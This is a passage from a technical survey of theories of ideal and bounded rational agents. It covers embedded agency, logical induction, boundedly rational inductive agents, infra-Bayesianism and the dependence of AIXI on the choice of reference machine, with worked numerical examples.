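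Wyeth tried to show that the loss disappears if the agent trusts itself enough. According to the theorem, if the environment is deterministic, then for any ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that the agent's policy is within ε of optimal whenever the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is running that policy in that environment. In Wyeth's words, "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." The agent would not have to be certain that it is running its own policy, so it could still learn that its actions were being corrupted.

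Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof was meant to go as follows:

1. The agent's estimate for its first action is close to the value of taking that action and then following its own policy in the true environment.
2. Its policy picks the action with the highest estimate at every later step, so one can replace the later values with maxima over actions.
3. After enough steps, the remaining rewards hardly count. The estimate is therefore almost as high as it would be under the optimal policy.
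4. If every action the agent takes is nearly optimal in this sense, the whole policy is nearly optimal.

The gap is at the second step. The agent maximises its estimates, but those estimates may be too low after an action that its policy wouldn't take. The highest estimate can then be far below the true maximum.

The island example shows why more self-trust doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. It gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows this policy, and 0.01 to a hypothesis in which it jumps half the time and then drowns nine times out of ten.

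When the agent considers jumping, it conditions on the jump, and the weight of the first hypothesis drops from 0.99 to zero because the agent's own policy never jumps. Under the second hypothesis, it has a one in ten chance of arriving, so jumping is worth 0.1 and the agent stays, as its policy prescribes. Increasing 0.99 to 0.999999 changes nothing, because any weight on a policy that never jumps disappears after a jump. The agent has as much self-trust as the theorem requires, but it still gets 0.5 when it could get 1.

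A second policy is equally consistent. If the agent assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that it jumps and swims, a jump confirms this hypothesis and the value of jumping exceeds 0.99, so the agent jumps. This form of self-trust can therefore support either a good policy or a bad one. A reflective oracle that selected the better of two consistent policies might exclude the bad one. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that "cooperative oracles" may allow a repair.

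The gap matters because Meulemans and colleagues proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead can keep an agent from ever reaching its best response. They fix this by increasing the planning depth over time, which makes the agent more and more like a sequential planner. Kim and Lee add random exploration, so a swimmer that meets the same choice again and again would sometimes jump and learn how it behaves in the water. Neither remedy proves Wyeth's theorem, because the theorem is about an agent that doesn't plan further ahead or explore on purpose.

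### Agents that the world can rewrite

Damage that corrupts only single actions is mild, because it leaves the policy intact for the next step. Radiation may instead rewrite the robot's program, and then the policy whose value we calculated no longer exists. In Orseau and Ring's 2012 theory of space-time embedded intelligence, this is the normal case, since the environment may replace the agent's program at every step.

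A history is then a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. A distribution ρ, which stands for the designers' knowledge of the world, gives the probability of each next program. A utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The value of a history up to step t is

$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t+1})\big].$$

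The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among programs up to a certain length. The formula has no separate terms for actions or percepts. Whatever the agent does or sees is part of how one program leads to the next.

Suppose one program for the cleaning robot enters every room and scores 1 per step, but at each step radiation has a 10% chance of turning it into a useless program that scores 0 forever. A second program avoids the irradiated rooms and scores 0.6 per step, with a 0.1% chance at each step of being turned into the useless program. If the weights on successive steps sum to 1 and each is 0.9 times the one before, the first program has a value of about 0.47 and the second about 0.59. The second is therefore better, although the first would be better, with a value of 1 against 0.6, if nothing could rewrite the programs. This comparison isn't possible in a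 theory where one policy produces all the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter object that the framework assumes too little to be a theory of intelligence. The formula supports their objection because it defines how to score a program but not how a good program would learn or plan. All the difficulty is in finding the highest-scoring program, and changing ρ can make almost any program the best one. For instance, if ρ replaces every starting program with the same successor, all programs with equal scores at the first step tie, including one that does nothing.

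Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is also a standard for designers, but they restrict the machine and the environments enough to derive optimal programs for simple tasks. Orseau and Ring's measure needs comparable restrictions before we can learn much from it about intelligent agents.

The measure changes the question about actions not taken, because a designer chooses the starting program from outside and the program doesn't have to value its own alternatives. If the designer of the twins installs the same program in both, each twin earns 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the designer should choose cooperation on purely causal grounds. If the designer controls only one twin and the other will cooperate anyway, a program that defects earns 5 instead of 3.

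Functional decision theory tries to give the agent the first designer's point of view by having it choose as though it were setting the output of every copy of its program. Meulemans and colleagues leave it aside because they find it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. One difficulty is deciding which other programs count as copies, since two programs may act alike in every case so far and differ in the next. A designer can ensure that two programs are copies by installing the same one twice, but the agent has to infer this from inside the environment.

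## Try limits that bounded reasoners can approach

The ideal agents discussed so far are defined with unlimited computing power and approximated afterward. Three other proposals start with reasoners that have done only a limited amount of computation. Logical induction deals with beliefs about mathematics and computation, bounded inductive rationality with choices, and infra-Bayesianism with worlds too complicated for the agent to describe in full.

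Each proposal sets a requirement for how a reasoner behaves in the long run. The requirement defines a limit if any two reasoners that meet it become more and more alike, but it is only a standard if two reasoners can meet it and stay different forever. For example, "the estimates approach π" defines a limit, while "the estimates stay above 3" is only a standard, because estimates near 4 and near 100 both meet it.

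### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Probability theory doesn't account for unfinished reasoning. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the theory requires anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit too, even before calculating it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this demand with one that a computer can meet. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 corresponds to a probability of 75%. Three things happen each day:

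1. A theorem prover publishes everything it has proved so far. On day n, this might be every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price for every sentence.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

What a trader's shares are worth depends on which sentences are true. Let a world W be an assignment of true or false to every sentence, let Dₙ be the theorems published by day n, and let W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ) be the trader's net worth in W after its first n trades. The trader exploits the market if the set

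$$\big\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader's net worth never falls below −$9.50. After the proof appears, it grows by $0.50 a day, so the trader exploits the market. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are $0.20 and $0.30, a trader can buy ten shares in each for a total of $5. The shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

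Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes more of the possible traders into account than on the day before.
2. It gives each trader a budget. If a trader has $1 left and its next trade could lose $4 in some remaining world, the algorithm shrinks the trade to a quarter of its size.
3. It combines all these traders into a single one, in such a way that the combined trader exploits the market if any individual trader does.
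4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's next trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The combined trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. It can't exploit the market, so no individual trader can either.

The fourth step works only if suitable prices exist. One can adjust any set of prices by raising the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit.

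Brouwer's theorem applies only if trades change continuously with prices. The sentence "my price today is below $0.50" shows why this matters. At prices below $0.50 the sentence is true and traders should buy it, and at $0.50 or more it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader has to switch gradually, so at some price it doesn't trade. A reflective oracle avoids the same kind of paradox by answering at random.

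### What logical inductors come to believe

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining $0.20 each time. Prices tend to 1 for every provable sentence and to 0 for every refutable one. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

Even a program that priced every sentence at 0 until it found a proof would eventually price the provable and refutable sentences correctly. Logical inductors do better by learning patterns before proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for input n. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n tends to 1, even if running the program on input n would take far more than n days. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy these sentences at a low price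 and profit each time a proof appeared.

Where there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor learns frequencies. For example, some digits of π are so remote that no efficient method predicts them. Along a list of such digits, the probability it assigns to "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.1, although the probability for each digit eventually goes to 0 or 1.

Two logical inductors for the same theory must therefore agree in the limit on everything the theory proves or refutes. They must also come to agree on many sentences long before anyone can check them.

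They need not agree on independent sentences, which the theory neither proves nor refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is at least C·2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant. Within these bounds there is a great deal of room, as the following argument shows in outline:

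1. Let φ be an independent sentence whose price in some logical inductor P tends to 1/2.
2. Define a second market Q by giving nine times as much weight to worlds in which φ is true. Its price for a sentence ψ is

$$Q_n(\psi)=\frac{9\,P_n(\psi\text{ and }\varphi)+P_n(\psi\text{ and not }\varphi)}{9\,P_n(\varphi)+P_n(\text{not }\varphi)}.$$

3. In Q, the price of φ tends to 0.9.
4. For any trade in Q, there is a trade in P that gains or loses nine times as much if φ is true and the same amount if φ is false.
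5. If a trader could exploit Q, a trader making the converted trades could therefore exploit P. No trader can exploit P, so Q is a logical inductor too.

Replacing 9 with another number can make the price of φ tend to any value between 0 and 1. No value is better than another under the criterion.

Independent sentences include all claims about the outside world. If b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on are new symbols that stand for observations, arithmetic neither proves nor refutes any claim about them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices of such claims work as a sequence predictor. This predictor gives every finite string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it, so its total penalty exceeds Solomonoff's by at most a fixed number of bits. Logical inductors all agree in the limit on the sentences that arithmetic proves or refutes,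 but they can have different priors about the world.

### Beliefs without choices

The criterion also places no limits on a logical inductor's beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all changed to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The algorithm also can't prioritize particular questions, so a user who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it work on that conjecture first.

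A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no choices, which is the greater difficulty for a theory of agents. The obvious remedy, taking the action with the highest expected reward according to its prices, can fail because those expectations may not be sensible for actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a deterministic agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it takes the ten. The price of "the agent takes the five" tends to 0, and so does the price of "the agent takes the five and gets $5". The second price divided by the first is the probability of getting $5 if the agent takes the five, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that this ratio is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues list the problem as open. They compare it to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a question that had reasonable answers before the theorem was proved.

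### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by not specifying what an untaken action would have led to. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses from a finite list of options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assign rewards to the other options.

The agent also has a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. A hypothesis isn't a model of the world. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes a choice and an estimate of its own reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

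1. It does not overestimate. Its average estimate, minus its average reward, tends to zero or less.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(\text{reward}_t-\text{promise}_t),$$

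must go to minus infinity over the rounds T in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

The two conditions are useful only together. An agent could meet the first by choosing badly and expecting little. The second requires it to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose promised rewards prove accurate, and the first then requires it to earn as much as it estimates.

One offer is designed to defeat an agent that knows the result of every computation. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will choose A, it also knows that B is worth 1, so it should choose B. If it knows that it will choose B, it should choose A. A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis "choose A and get 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so its record stays at 0. The agent can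 reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate is at least 1/2 from some point on. The agent must then earn 1/2 on average, and only A pays that.

A similar argument applies to bets on computations the agent can't finish. Suppose in each round it can take a known payment x or the value of a remote binary digit of π. If no efficient method predicts these digits, a BRIA learns to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2. Under a theory that assumes unlimited computation, the only guidance would be to work out the digit, which the agent can't do.

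### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control of the agent, and none can bid more than the reward it promises or the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can no longer win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with little money eventually gets another test.

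The paper's example of a suitable allowance gives hypothesis number i 1/(n·i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. But the tenth hypothesis gets so little that, if a rival always bids 0.5, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to match that bid. Replacing n with √n in the formula also produces a BRIA. This cuts the wait to about 660 rounds but raises the bound on overestimation after 1,000 rounds to 0.10 per round.

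The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable, by an argument similar to Putnam's diagonal argument. If the agent ran as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could run a copy of the agent, always recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this hypothesis, so it would never gather evidence against it.

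A BRIA is therefore not among its own hypotheses. This is less of a problem than it is for AIXI, because a BRIA's guarantees concern only promises and rewards, and they hold even if none of the BRIA's hypotheses about the world or itself is true.

A BRIA has two main weaknesses. It maximises the reward of the present round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. It also has to keep testing promises of high reward, however dangerous the tests are, much as an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring.

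### What happens when two BRIAs meet

Suppose two BRIAs play the prisoner's dilemma in every round, with the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. (Dividing by 5 would bring these into the required range.) Defecting guarantees a player at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a type of game theory result showing that many outcomes are possible. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 on average, some pair of BRIAs converges to that pattern or to one as close to it as desired.

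Both may cooperate in almost every round and average 3. The first may instead defect in half the rounds while the second keeps cooperating, so the first averages about 4 and the second about 1.5. Or both may defect in almost every round and average barely more than 1.

Agents who care only about the present round can cooperate, even though defecting yields more whatever the other does, because of when they test their hypotheses. Suppose both usually cooperate and estimate a reward of 3. Each has to keep testing hypotheses that recommend defection and promise more than 3. If they always run these tests in the same rounds, each test yields 1, so the hypothesis loses more than 2 from its record each time and defection looks bad to both players. If they test in different rounds, defection yields 5, enough to fulfill a hypothesis's promise of 4, so cooperation breaks down. The two conditions don't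 determine when the agents run their tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues welcome the theorem because it allows cooperation that standard learning methods rule out. But it also counts against a unique ideal, because if being ideal means being a BRIA, a prisoner's dilemma between two ideal agents has no definite outcome. Each agent is guaranteed only the payoff it could secure against the worst opponent.

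They don't expect a theory that avoids the wait for long-run behaviour. They think a theory of how to make the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem "cannot exist". Bounded-optimal programs do exist, but are usually hard to find.

### Beliefs that describe part of the world

A BRIA's hypotheses are useful even though they leave most of the world undescribed. Infra-Bayesianism gives such hypotheses a probabilistic form. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel (Diffractor), who also suggested the swimmer example. Kosoy introduced the theory to a wider audience in an interview with Filan (2021).

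An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses the standard term credal set for a closed, convex set of distributions, where convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The agent chooses the action whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, just as expected utility follows from other axioms.

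Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It can bet a ticket on heads or tails, and the ticket pays 1 if it wins. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.3 for heads and 0.4 for tails. If the agent can split the ticket equally, it gets 0.5 whatever happens, so it splits. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the range would give heads a probability of 0.45, value tails at 0.55, and bet everything on tails. By the Bayesian's estimate, the infra-Bayesian gives up 0.05 in return for a guaranteed 0.5.

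Such a set can leave open whatever the agent can't predict. In the copying environment, where every even bit repeats the bit before it, Solomonoff's hypotheses have to predict the odd bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain every distribution in which the even bits are copies, whatever the odd bits are. If the agent earns 1 for each correct guess, this hypothesis guarantees it an average of 0.75 per guess. It can guess every even bit correctly, and it can get half of the odd bits right by tossing a fair coin whose result they can't depend on. The agent still needs a hypothesis that contains the true distribution, but it no longer needs a complete description of its world, or of a rival as complex as itself.

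The sets can't be too wide, though. If the agent knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0 and 1, then betting on heads and betting on tails are both worth 0 in the worst case. If the sets are too narrow, they may exclude the truth, and then the guarantees no longer hold.

### Updating a set of distributions

An infra-Bayesian agent also can't simply condition each distribution on what it has observed. Suppose a light will show green or red, and the agent considers two distributions. Green has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the light is red, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it is green, the agent chooses between a risky option, which gives 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, and a safe option, which gives 0.6 under either.

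Before the light comes on, the plan to take the risk is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 under the first distribution and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the second, so its worst case is 0.9. The safe plan is worth 0.64 and 0.96, so its worst case is 0.64, and the agent plans to take the risk. But if the agent sees green and conditions both distributions on it, the risky option is worth 0 in the worst case and the safe one is worth 0.6, so the agent abandons its plan.

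Infra-Bayesian agents solve this by attaching a number, called an offset, to each distribution. The offset records the expected reward from events that didn't happen. After a green light, the two distributions keep their weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and get offsets of 0.1 and 0.9. The calculation is then the same as before the light came on, so the agent follows its plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds learning agents with beliefs of this form. The advantage in its title is in worst-case performance, which these agents optimise, so it isn't evidence that they would do better on average.

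### A regret bound

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't know in advance which of its hypotheses is true, so it has to learn. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* measures the agent's regret against the reward it could guarantee in the worst case if it knew the true hypothesis. Matching this benchmark is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

In a simple case, the agent chooses from the same options in every round, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It has H hypotheses and T rounds. A hypothesis is true if the world always draws from one of its distributions, although the world may change distributions from round to round, even in response to the agent. The following method works:

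1. Let V be the highest reward that a hypothesis guarantees for some option. Follow the remaining hypothesis with the largest V by taking that option.
2. Drop a hypothesis if following it for n rounds has earned less than nV by more than √(n ln T).
3. A standard bound on runs of bad luck, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, shows that the agent drops the true hypothesis with probability at most 1/T.
4. As long as the true hypothesis remains, the agent follows hypotheses that promise at least as much as the true one guarantees. Its total shortfall is then no more than the shortfalls it tolerated before dropping hypotheses. Adding these up gives

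$$R_T\ \le\ \sqrt{H\,T\ln T}+H+1.$$

With ten hypotheses, the agent's regret is at most 0.097 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million, even though it never learns what the world will do.

The published work covers harder cases. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* allows infinitely many options, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes worlds whose state changes. One example in the second paper is a type of hypothesis that recommends a single action in each state and makes no prediction about the other actions. For the recommended action, it guarantees only that the expected reward plus the expected score of the next state is at least some constant c.

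Suppose such a hypothesis recommends cleaning when the robot's battery is charged, with c = 0.8, and scores the next state 0.5 if the battery is still charged and 0 if it is flat. If the battery is certain to stay charged, the hypothesis guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.3. If it stays charged with probability 0.6, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5. A BRIA's hypothesis also recommends an action and promises a result, but the promise here takes the robot's later prospects into account.

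The bound above assumes that every choice is reversible. If the options are the two doors from the trap example, the agent can't drop a bad hypothesis in time.

### An agent without a fixed boundary

The infra-Bayesian agent described so far is still dualistic, because it has a list of options and receives outcomes through a fixed channel. Kosoy and Appel remove the channel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses jointly describe what programs output and what state the physical universe is in. The agent is one of these programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs, so the agent can locate itself in the universe.

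Roughly, a universe runs a program if something in the universe depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs "left" or "right". In one universe, a robot turns whichever way the program outputs. In another, the robot turns left regardless of the output. Only the first universe runs the program, so an agent that is this program can influence only the first.

This answers the puzzle of the two robots that run the same program. If the wheels of both robots depend on the program's output, its choice controls both bodies, and nobody has to specify the agent's boundary first. If radiation makes a robot turn left regardless of the program, the program no longer controls the robot in that room, and a hypothesis can represent this directly.

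The method doesn't settle every question about copies. Suppose two programs have always behaved alike. Under one hypothesis, their outputs may be linked, so that the agent's choice determines both, while under another they may differ. The choice between these hypotheses depends on the agent's prior. Choosing between them was also a difficulty for functional decision theory.

The original version had a monotonicity requirement, which meant an agent could never prefer that an additional program not run. It therefore couldn't object to a simulation of someone in pain. The post *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* calls this requirement the theory's biggest limitation and gives new definitions that remove it.

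Physicalism also doesn't remove traps, so an agent still can't in general learn which physical universe it is in. With ample computing power, the agent can learn mathematics as long as its calculations have no side effects, but they do have side effects in Soares's game with the thermometer.

### One agent or many?

Of the three proposals, logical induction comes closest to defining a limit. Any two logical inductors for the same theory approach the same beliefs about everything the theory can settle, which is a limit in the strongest sense, and one that computable reasoners approach. But those final beliefs just list what the theory proves and refutes, and any competent reasoner would eventually reach them. For sentences the theory can't settle, including every claim about the outside world, the criterion is a standard that very different reasoners can meet rather than a limit they all approach.

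The other two proposals set a minimum for what an agent earns, and agents can meet it in different ways. Suppose the coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 in fact lands heads 60% of the time. An agent that always splits its ticket earns 0.5 per round, and one that always bets on heads earns 0.6. The worst-case value is 0.5, so neither has any regret, although they never act alike. BRIAs behave more uniformly in simple decisions, such as those about the digits of π, where all BRIAs that can't predict the digits come to make the same choices in nearly every round. They no longer agree in this way when they face one another.

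Stricter versions of each standard don't narrow the field to one agent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the polynomial time limit on traders isn't essential, and a designer could use linear-time traders or slower ones. Allowing more traders excludes some markets but doesn't fix the price of an independent sentence, because the argument about the market Q works for any class of traders that can make the converted trades. For BRIAs, each larger class of hypotheses requires an agent that runs slightly longer than the class allows, so the series has no last member. The folk theorem also holds whatever sets of hypotheses the two players use.

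Wyeth doubts that theories of uncertainty about computation will produce an ideal. He divides them into those that assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations and those that don't. He places updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations, in the first group. He expects a proper version to be hard to find because it would require much of computational complexity theory. He says the best current proposals are advertised as beating every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves.

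The auction partly addresses this complaint, because a BRIA needs hardly more time per round than the hypotheses it tests. But it can take a great many rounds to find a useful hypothesis. A useful 100-bit program could be anywhere among the 2¹⁰⁰ programs of that length, and with an allowance that shrinks as 1/i², its first serious test might not come for far longer than the age of the universe. A designer who knew which programs were useful could put them first, but that would rely on the designer's intelligence rather than the agent's.

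Infra-Bayesianism belongs to Wyeth's second group, and he finds it more promising the more he looks into it. He describes it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties. He worries that a superintelligent agent could have tinkered further than we have, in which case a theory of our best algorithms might describe only the agents we build ourselves.

This worry applies to all three proposals, since a proof that an agent performs at least to a certain level doesn't show how well the best agent could do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's abilities and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. AIXI does provide an upper bound, but it doesn't show how close an agent with a given computer can come to it.

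## Test whether the result depends on arbitrary choices

AIXI sets an upper bound only relative to a chosen reference machine. Reflective agents also depend on an oracle, and self-predicting agents depend on how their prior links their own policy to the rest of the world. An ideal is invariant if such choices don't affect it, or if experience eventually removes their effect. The evidence for invariance is strong for prediction and much weaker for action.

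### Changing the reference machine

A universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads a translator. If the translator takes 300 bits, every program becomes at most 300 bits longer. For any two universal machines U and V, there is therefore a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c.$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two machines but not on the string, so it matters less as strings get longer.

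The theorem also applies to prediction. A 300-bit translator divides the true hypothesis's prior weight by at most 2³⁰⁰. This adds at most 300 bits to the bound on a mixture's excess penalty, which is its total penalty minus the true hypothesis's. Theorists often measure a predictor's error at each step as the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, summed over the possible next symbols. The expected error is at most the expected excess penalty in natural-logarithm units (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69). The bound on the total expected error therefore grows by at most 300 ln 2, or about 208, however long the sequence is. Over a million steps, that averages about 0.0002 per step.

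The protection is weak for short sequences. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit incurs a penalty of one bit per step, so an allowance of 300 bits covers 300 steps of pure guessing.

### Why agents lack this protection

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at every step by pressing the left button. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to a world in which pressing anything else leads to a reward of 0 forever. Trying the right button is then worth at most 0.001, so the agent keeps pressing left. While it does so, all its hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the probability of that world stays at 0.999. If the right button actually gives 1 at every step, the agent never finds out. Making the agent more patient wouldn't help, because rewards of 0 forever are worth 0 at every discount factor.

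Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can make an agent behave in this way. They construct such a dogmatic prior from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε:

1. Let ν be a world that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Because π is computable and ξ is lower semicomputable, ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class.
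2. Define a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is also universal.
3. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts. The weight of ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), whatever the agent sees.
4. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) overall. If following π is worth more than ε, it is the only optimal choice.

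With ε = 0.001, the weight of ν is 0.999, as it was for the agent at the buttons. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits here, to run the ordinary machine's programs. Switching to this machine raises the bound on a predictor's total expected error by about 7, but it can make the agent lose half the available reward at every step.

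Other tasks have the same problem. In a sequence prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. Their construction also works on any other Bayesian agent that considers worlds with permanent punishment, including the reflective agents, if we can reweight its prior freely.

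Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on the choice of machine. Suppose AIXI for a standard machine goes left on its first move. We can choose another machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to a world in which going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and going right first leads to a reward of 1 forever. On the Legg-Hutter score for that machine, the original AIXI gets at most 0.001, while any policy that starts by going right gets at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any margin, we can choose a machine for which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Leike therefore calls the score "entirely subjective".

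The result is stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime. For every policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life. Any policy can therefore count as AIXI, so AIXI can't serve as a standard until we choose a prior.

Leike and Hutter also describe a prior under which an agent with a fixed lifetime has no preferences. The reference machine reads one extra random bit for each step of the agent's life and swaps the effects of the two actions whenever the bit is 1. For every world that rewards one action at some step, an equally likely world rewards the other, so all policies are equally good. They consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

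### Ruling out the bad machines

One possible remedy is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The restriction also still allows some dogmatic priors. Translating from the dogmatic machine back to the ordinary one requires a description of π, but this is very short for a policy such as "always press left". In the other direction, even a limit of 3 bits would allow ε = 1/8. The world of ruin would then have a weight of 8/9, and an agent earning 0.2 would never depart from its policy.

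Another idea, from Shane Legg and Joel Veness, is a symmetric prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to get this is to give each world the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. This initially balances fear of a bad outcome with hope for a good one, but observations can upset the balance. Suppose nearly all the weight is on a world that gives a reward of 0.6 for pressing left and 0 forever after pressing right, and on its mirror image, which gives 0.4 for left and 1 forever after right. The agent presses left to find out which world it is in. If it receives 0.6, the mirror image is ruled out, and the agent still fears that pressing right will give it 0 forever.

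In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive a natural preference among machines from the machines themselves. In his example, an ordinary universal machine fed random input prints a particular string of a million random bits with a probability of about 2 to the power −1,000,000. A second machine prints the same string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. The second machine is also universal, but it prints the string with a probability of more than 1/2.

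The second machine can imitate the ordinary one by reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, which may change how it processes the rest of the input, and the walk moves to the machine that matches the resulting behavior. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be the machine's natural weight. For example, if the walk went from an unnatural machine to a natural one with probability 1/2 and back with probability 1/1,000, it would spend about 99.8% of its time at the natural machine.

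Müller proves that no such pattern exists for the set of all machines. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. If the chances of leaving the chain at successive steps were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a walk that entered it would have about a 58% chance of never leaving. The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of machines, but then we have to choose which set to use.

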